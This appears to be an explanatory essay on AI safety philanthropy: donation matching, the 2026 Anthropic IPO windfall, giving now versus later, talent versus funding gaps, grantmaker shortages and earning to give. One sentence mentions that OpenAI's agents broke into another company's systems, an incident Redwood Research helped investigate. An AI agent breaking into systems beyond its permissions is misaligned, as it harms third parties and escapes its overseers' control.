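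If Good Ventures matches a one-dollar donation in full, the project receives two dollars and Good Ventures has one less to spend elsewhere. The donation is then worth 2v − L, where v is the value of a dollar to the project and L is the value of Good Ventures' last dollar. With v = 3 and L = 1, this is 5. The matching adds nothing if the project is exactly at the bar, where v equals L, or if Good Ventures would have given the second dollar anyway.

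Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that its staff can typically offer outside donors opportunities they believe are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gives several reasons for this estimate but no calculation. Some good projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope. Policy groups can gain credibility from the right funders, such as European donors for work on European policy. Independent funders also catch mistakes. Open Philanthropy had been slow to expand technical safety funding, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, was already making grants in that area.

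The staff also argued that the whole field was short of money, since climate philanthropy was about twenty times as large. That is a reason to give to AI safety, but it does not explain why an outsider's dollar should do more than Good Ventures' next one. Matching could explain much of the range. If Good Ventures fully matched a donation to projects worth 1.5 to 3 times its last dollar, each donated dollar would be worth two to five times that last dollar, though there is no sign that the staff derived the figure this way.

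Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting donors, and the same article invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. But Coefficient Giving also admits there that its main funder's next dollar does less good than someone else's could, and it recommends two independent advisers. The claim covers only opportunities its staff have picked out for donors, so it is weak evidence about the average gift to AI safety. It also dates from October 2025, before Coefficient Giving's large expansion in 2026. The additional money may have closed some of the gaps, although it would not have removed the need for independent donors.

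### Giving before or after the Anthropic money arrives

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Much of that wealth is meant for charity, though not all for AI safety. The amounts below use the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, with figures from Canelakes converted where necessary.

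| Source | Approximate value | When it can be given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Sales restricted for up to 180 days |
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Sales restricted for up to 365 days, with some shares eligible at around 180 |

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Some may then put those shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for giving the money away.

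People disagree about how much Anthropic-related money will go to useful safety work. The LessWrong comment *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guesses that 17% of the founders' share of the company will go to good AI safety work. The commenter expects most Anthropic-related donations to pay for inoffensive research of the kind AI companies already do. If the founders own a tenth of a company worth $1.5 trillion, 17% of their share is about $25 billion, or roughly 25 years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at the 2026 rate. Even on this pessimistic view, ordinary safety research could become much easier to fund, while work that AI company shareholders dislike might not.

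Coefficient Giving may also become less dominant. Pollard reports that Berger expects it to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". A donor would then have to ask whether any of several large funders would have paid for a project, which would make displacement harder to estimate.

The coming money is a reason to give soon, as Oehlsen argued when she explained why Coefficient Giving was in a hurry. If funding for AI safety doubles by the end of 2028, the next dollar will then do half as much good under the logarithmic formula. A donor who waits until then would need a return of about 41% a year to break even, or about 14% under the formula for GiveWell's programmes. A gift made before spring 2027 also reaches a group before most of the new donors can give.

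Small donors gain nothing by hurrying if a large funder has already moved money forward until a dollar does as much good in 2028 as in 2026. A large funder that thinks a dollar will do more good in 2026 should do this, and Coefficient Giving has been speeding up, but it can only bring forward what its staff can assess. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, but the warning fits Coefficient Giving's own complaints about staffing. Donors who already know a good group can avoid the delay by giving to it directly.

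The case for waiting is that money may become more useful once AI can do much of the work. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Hoffman instead expected opportunities to make AI safer to disappear quickly as AI approached human ability.

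Even if some money should be saved for later, it need not come from small donors. Hoffman imagined two possible emergencies in ten years' time, each with a 5% chance of happening. Spending $100 million would save a million lives in one and 100,000 in the other, while each $100 million not needed for an emergency would save 1,000 lives. The first $100 million set aside saves about 55,700 lives in expectation, but the second saves only about 1,250, because it is needed only in the unlikely case that both emergencies happen. Good Ventures and Anthropic's shareholders already hold large sums that they could spend in a crisis, so a small donor's savings would mostly add to the less valuable part of the reserve.

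Those large sums could shrink together, however. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. Its example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy also assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. One commenter on Chen's questions got an estimate from Claude of the chance that the leading AI companies' value or revenue would collapse by something like 80% within two years. Claude's estimate was 10%, and the commenter would have guessed higher.

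This gives some donors a reason to keep a reserve outside AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that safety funding doubles and a 10% chance that a crash cuts it to a fifth of its present level. By the logarithmic formula, a dollar saved in cash is worth 0.5 times as much as a dollar given today in the first case and 5 times as much in the second, or 0.95 times as much on average. If the savings are in AI shares that lose 80% in the crash, the average is only 0.55, before counting any gains in the first case. Both averages are lower if the crash also makes dangerous AI less imminent.

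Donors who hold AI shares therefore have more reason to sell early, even if they don't donate the proceeds immediately. After reading the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender's estimate, one person sold $200,000 more OpenAI stock than planned to donate quickly. Most Anthropic employees will have to wait until spring to do the same.

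## Whether money or people is scarcer, and the case for earning to give

Most donors have no AI shares to sell and can give only what they earn. Some earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Others could work on AI safety themselves. The choice between earning to give and direct work depends partly on whether the field is shorter of money or people, and the usual answer to that question has changed at least twice since 2015.

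### What "talent-constrained" means

In the strict sense, a field is talent-constrained if more money achieves nothing until more people join. AI safety isn't talent-constrained in this sense, because money still buys computing power and better pay when good researchers are hard to find. People usually use the term more loosely, to mean that one more capable person would add more than a donation equal to the cost of employing them. A field is funding-constrained if the donation would add more.

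The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which did most to spread the idea, gave a definition in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018). An organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could get a job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Whether an organisation meets this definition therefore depends on what candidates could earn elsewhere. Suppose one group needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and both hires would do equal good. The second group may count as more talent-constrained simply because good organisers can't earn much in business. An organisation can also be short of both money and people, or of neither if its managers have no time to supervise anyone new.

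The supply of people depends partly on money, which pays for training and salaries. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, was $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a student side project. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety, though some of them would have entered the field anyway.

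Higher pay is a less efficient way to get more staff. 80,000 Hours imagined an organisation with ten equally paid employees that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the raise, hiring the new person costs 2.1 times the old salary. When every group in a small field raises its pay, some of the money only moves people from one group to another.

Training and recruitment take years, while a large funder can arrive or disappear in months. The field is likely to be short of people for a while after a new funder arrives, and it will be short of money after one collapses.

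### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) in November 2015, soon after Open Philanthropy and other large funders had entered the field. Open Philanthropy itself had difficulty hiring. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's choice of causes had depended partly on whether it could find the right person to lead the work.

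The best-known evidence comes from two surveys of leaders and staff at effective altruism organisations, including Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and several AI safety groups. 80,000 Hours published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Respondents said how much money they would need today to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three years. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding limited their organisation.

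| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median compensation for a senior hire | $1 million | $3 million |
| Median compensation for a junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average rating for talent | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average rating for funding | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Only about 25 people answered the compensation questions each year. The average for a senior hire fell slightly while the median tripled, so the rise in the median may be mostly noise.

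The 2018 median for a junior hire, spread over three years, is $150,000 a year. Even at face value, this means a typical junior employee who could have given the same organisation more than $150,000 a year should have considered doing that instead of working there. The median for a senior hire is $1 million a year, which few people could give.

Another question in the 2017 survey suggested a smaller gap between money and people. Respondents thought that doubling their funding for three years would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 49% more. These averages give larger organisations more weight; the unweighted figures are 36% and 48%.

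80,000 Hours also asked in 2018 how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. But 80,000 Hours warned that respondents may have differed on what the money would otherwise do. Some may have compared the researcher with that year's AI grants, and others with Open Philanthropy's last dollar, which might go to global health thirty years later. Anyone who thought that last dollar would do little good would have given a high figure even for an ordinary researcher.

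80,000 Hours never had much confidence in these numbers. Its May 2019 reassessment, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, concluded that mistakes had probably pushed them up. Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. Losing a colleague is also easier to picture than how the team would adjust or what it could do with the money. In addition, an organisation that can easily raise funds will ask for a lot of compensation for losing a hire, because another donation is of little use to it.

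Some of the value was probably real. Recent hires had already been through recruitment and training, so they were worth more than an unknown applicant. Small differences in ability can also lead to large differences in net value. If two people produce $150,000 and $110,000 of value a year and each takes up $100,000 of managers' time, the first adds five times as much net value as the second.

The charity advised people not to rely on the figures when choosing a career. They were most relevant to someone who already had a job offer and was deciding whether to take it or earn to give to the same organisation. Most people had no offer, since these organisations accepted fewer than 10% of applications and had only 20 to 40 openings a year between them. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours said that the term "talent gaps" had confused readers, and that it was more useful to name the specific skills a field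 needed.

### The shortage of money in 2023

The collapse of FTX in late 2022 made money scarcer than people in part of the field. In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers used to have money left after funding everything they found promising, but no longer did. He was mostly passing on what he had heard. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round, had reportedly received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Wentworth's own work, was also short of money. One commenter explained that the promise of FTX money had drawn many people into the field, and they were still looking for funding after it was gone.

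Other replies to Wentworth suggest that the field was short of both money and grantmakers. One commenter said Open Philanthropy staff had told them they didn't have enough qualified people to hand out money quickly. Another counted 53 AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and 135 from the Long-Term Future Fund, averaging $38,000. The Long-Term Future Fund was assessing more grants, apparently with part-time staff, and was running out of money. But a lack of staff can't fully explain Open Philanthropy's caution, since it had also just raised its funding bar.

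Someone at FAR, an AI safety research group, said the group would still rather hire a person who met its standard than have that person donate. But they said the gap between the two had narrowed so much that people with excellent earning potential and limited fit for AI safety might do more good by donating.

### The grantmaker shortage of 2026

By May 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, had far more money and said it was short of staff. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people could find and check ways to spend it. He estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly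 more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. When a strong candidate declined an offer, the team often hired nobody instead, and it routinely ended hiring rounds with fewer people than planned.

Muehlhauser's colleagues assess applications and renew old grants, but they increasingly look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them. His examples of missing projects included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application, and the team had closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work. Founders were scarce as well, but grantmakers could find more by spending longer looking.

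The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked how money could be idle when good groups wanted more. He named five that he thought could use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund hires temporary staff who move millions of dollars to groups like these within a month or two. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if the job is too hard for temporary staff, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

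Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group he rated highly might still lack money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It may have uses for the money that do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

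Only the last two reasons are about a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving chooses not to fund work below its bar, and more staff wouldn't change that unless they changed the bar. A group that wants independent funders needs donors, so Muehlhauser's first reason supports earning to give. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. That information would help other donors too.

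Muehlhauser also said that temporary assessors mostly respond to applications, while new hires on his team would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations. That answers Alexander's comparison, but the case then depends on how well those organisations turn out. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave no success rate, and one sceptical reader wanted much more evidence before taking such a job.

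Another reader doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. By a rough count, about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, or 28 people and perhaps three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could do useful work if they were funded. The objection is fair, but nobody has a good estimate of that number.

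The hiring round also drew criticism. Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications, and later told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500. Muehlhauser said that few applicants met the standard and managers had little time to train weaker ones. Inexperience did not always rule people out, since he had hired four people straight from university or graduate school who moved large sums within 18 months. Critics thought he should lower the standard or hire more managers.

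Later in the year, Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main limit on its impact. It also thought the wider field had more promising projects than people to work on them.

### What a grantmaker adds

The $30 million in Muehlhauser's estimate is money moved, which is much more than the value a grantmaker adds. Without the extra grantmaker, the money would still exist and could do good later. If a year's delay reduces its value by 20%, preventing the delay is worth $6 million.

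The 20% is only an illustration, but it is within the range implied by the two formulas for diminishing returns. If AI safety funding doubles over two years, they imply yearly losses of about 29% and 12%. At those rates, delaying $30 million by a year costs $8.8 million or $3.7 million, before counting any return on the savings. The cost is higher if staff are just as busy next year and the money has to wait longer. A grantmaker who also makes the $30 million do 10% more good, through better choices or advice to grantees, adds another $3 million in value.

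However, an extra grantmaker would probably work on worse-than-average grants. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* argues that the top grants are far better than the marginal ones, even when grants are judged in advance. If existing staff already handle the best grants, a new colleague gets more of those near the bar, and a grant exactly at the bar is no better than saving the money.

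Still, a grantmaker who adds only $1 million a year does more than most donors could. This is also a reason to question the hiring standard, since rejecting someone who would add $1 million makes sense only if they would use up managers' time worth more than that or might make seriously harmful grants. The risk of harmful grants is real, and one commenter cited Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks terrible in hindsight.

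### Earning to give or working directly

Suppose someone can either donate $100,000 a year or take an AI safety job that pays $150,000 and do $600,000 worth of good a year. The figures are invented. A dollar's worth of good here means the good done by the largest funder's last dollar, so a gift that only frees up that funder's money is worth its face value.

| Choice | Value added per year |
|---|---|
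| Donating to a project the large funder would have supported | $100,000 |
| Donating to a neglected project that is three times as good | $300,000 |
| Taking a job that would otherwise stay empty | $450,000 |
| Taking a job from a runner-up who would do it 90% as well | $60,000 |

The salary counts as a cost only if the job would otherwise stay empty, because only then would the employer save it. The $60,000 is too low if the runner-up finds other useful work, as a strong candidate in a small field often will. But personal fit matters a lot, because if the runner-up would do the job half as well, taking it adds $300,000, the same as the best donation in the table. Someone who can give $150,000 a year to equally neglected projects adds as much as even someone who takes a job that would otherwise stay empty.

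The chance of being hired affects how much to give up for a job, but it is rarely a reason not to apply. Suppose an application takes a week, which costs about $2,000 in donations, and the job would otherwise stay empty. If taking the job is worth $1.05 million more than an ordinary donation over three years, applying is worthwhile when the chance of being hired is above 0.2%. Giving up two years of donations to retrain costs $200,000, so it requires a chance of about 19%. That is far above the usual success rate for a single application, though training can open up several jobs.

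In 2018 80,000 Hours advised people who might fit a field's main shortages to pursue those jobs first, trying them out on a small scale and keeping a backup plan. It still recommended earning to give to people whose skills didn't match. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd said in May 2026, on the *Your Biggest Lever* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a really good organisation could raise a lot of money quickly, but that more funding still helped because there was always more to do. He encouraged people to consider joining organisations as well as founding them. He thought entrepreneurial people undervalued joining because making someone else's group 5% more effective is less satisfying. He also thought retraining could be worthwhile despite short timelines, since a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost time in about five years.

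Direct work looks best for people who could start an organisation, manage researchers or assess grants. A gift of $100,000 is 0.01% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026, while one more grantmaker would add 2% to the estimated total of 50. Earning to give looks best for people who have high incomes and are poorly suited to these jobs, especially if they know of good groups that need independent money or that do political work foundations can't support.

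The timing of the donations also matters. An established high earner can give now, but a graduate starting a high-paying career would donate mostly after the Anthropic money begins to arrive, when each dollar may do less good. Wentworth warned in 2023, when money was short, that choosing to earn to give was a bet on the shortage lasting.
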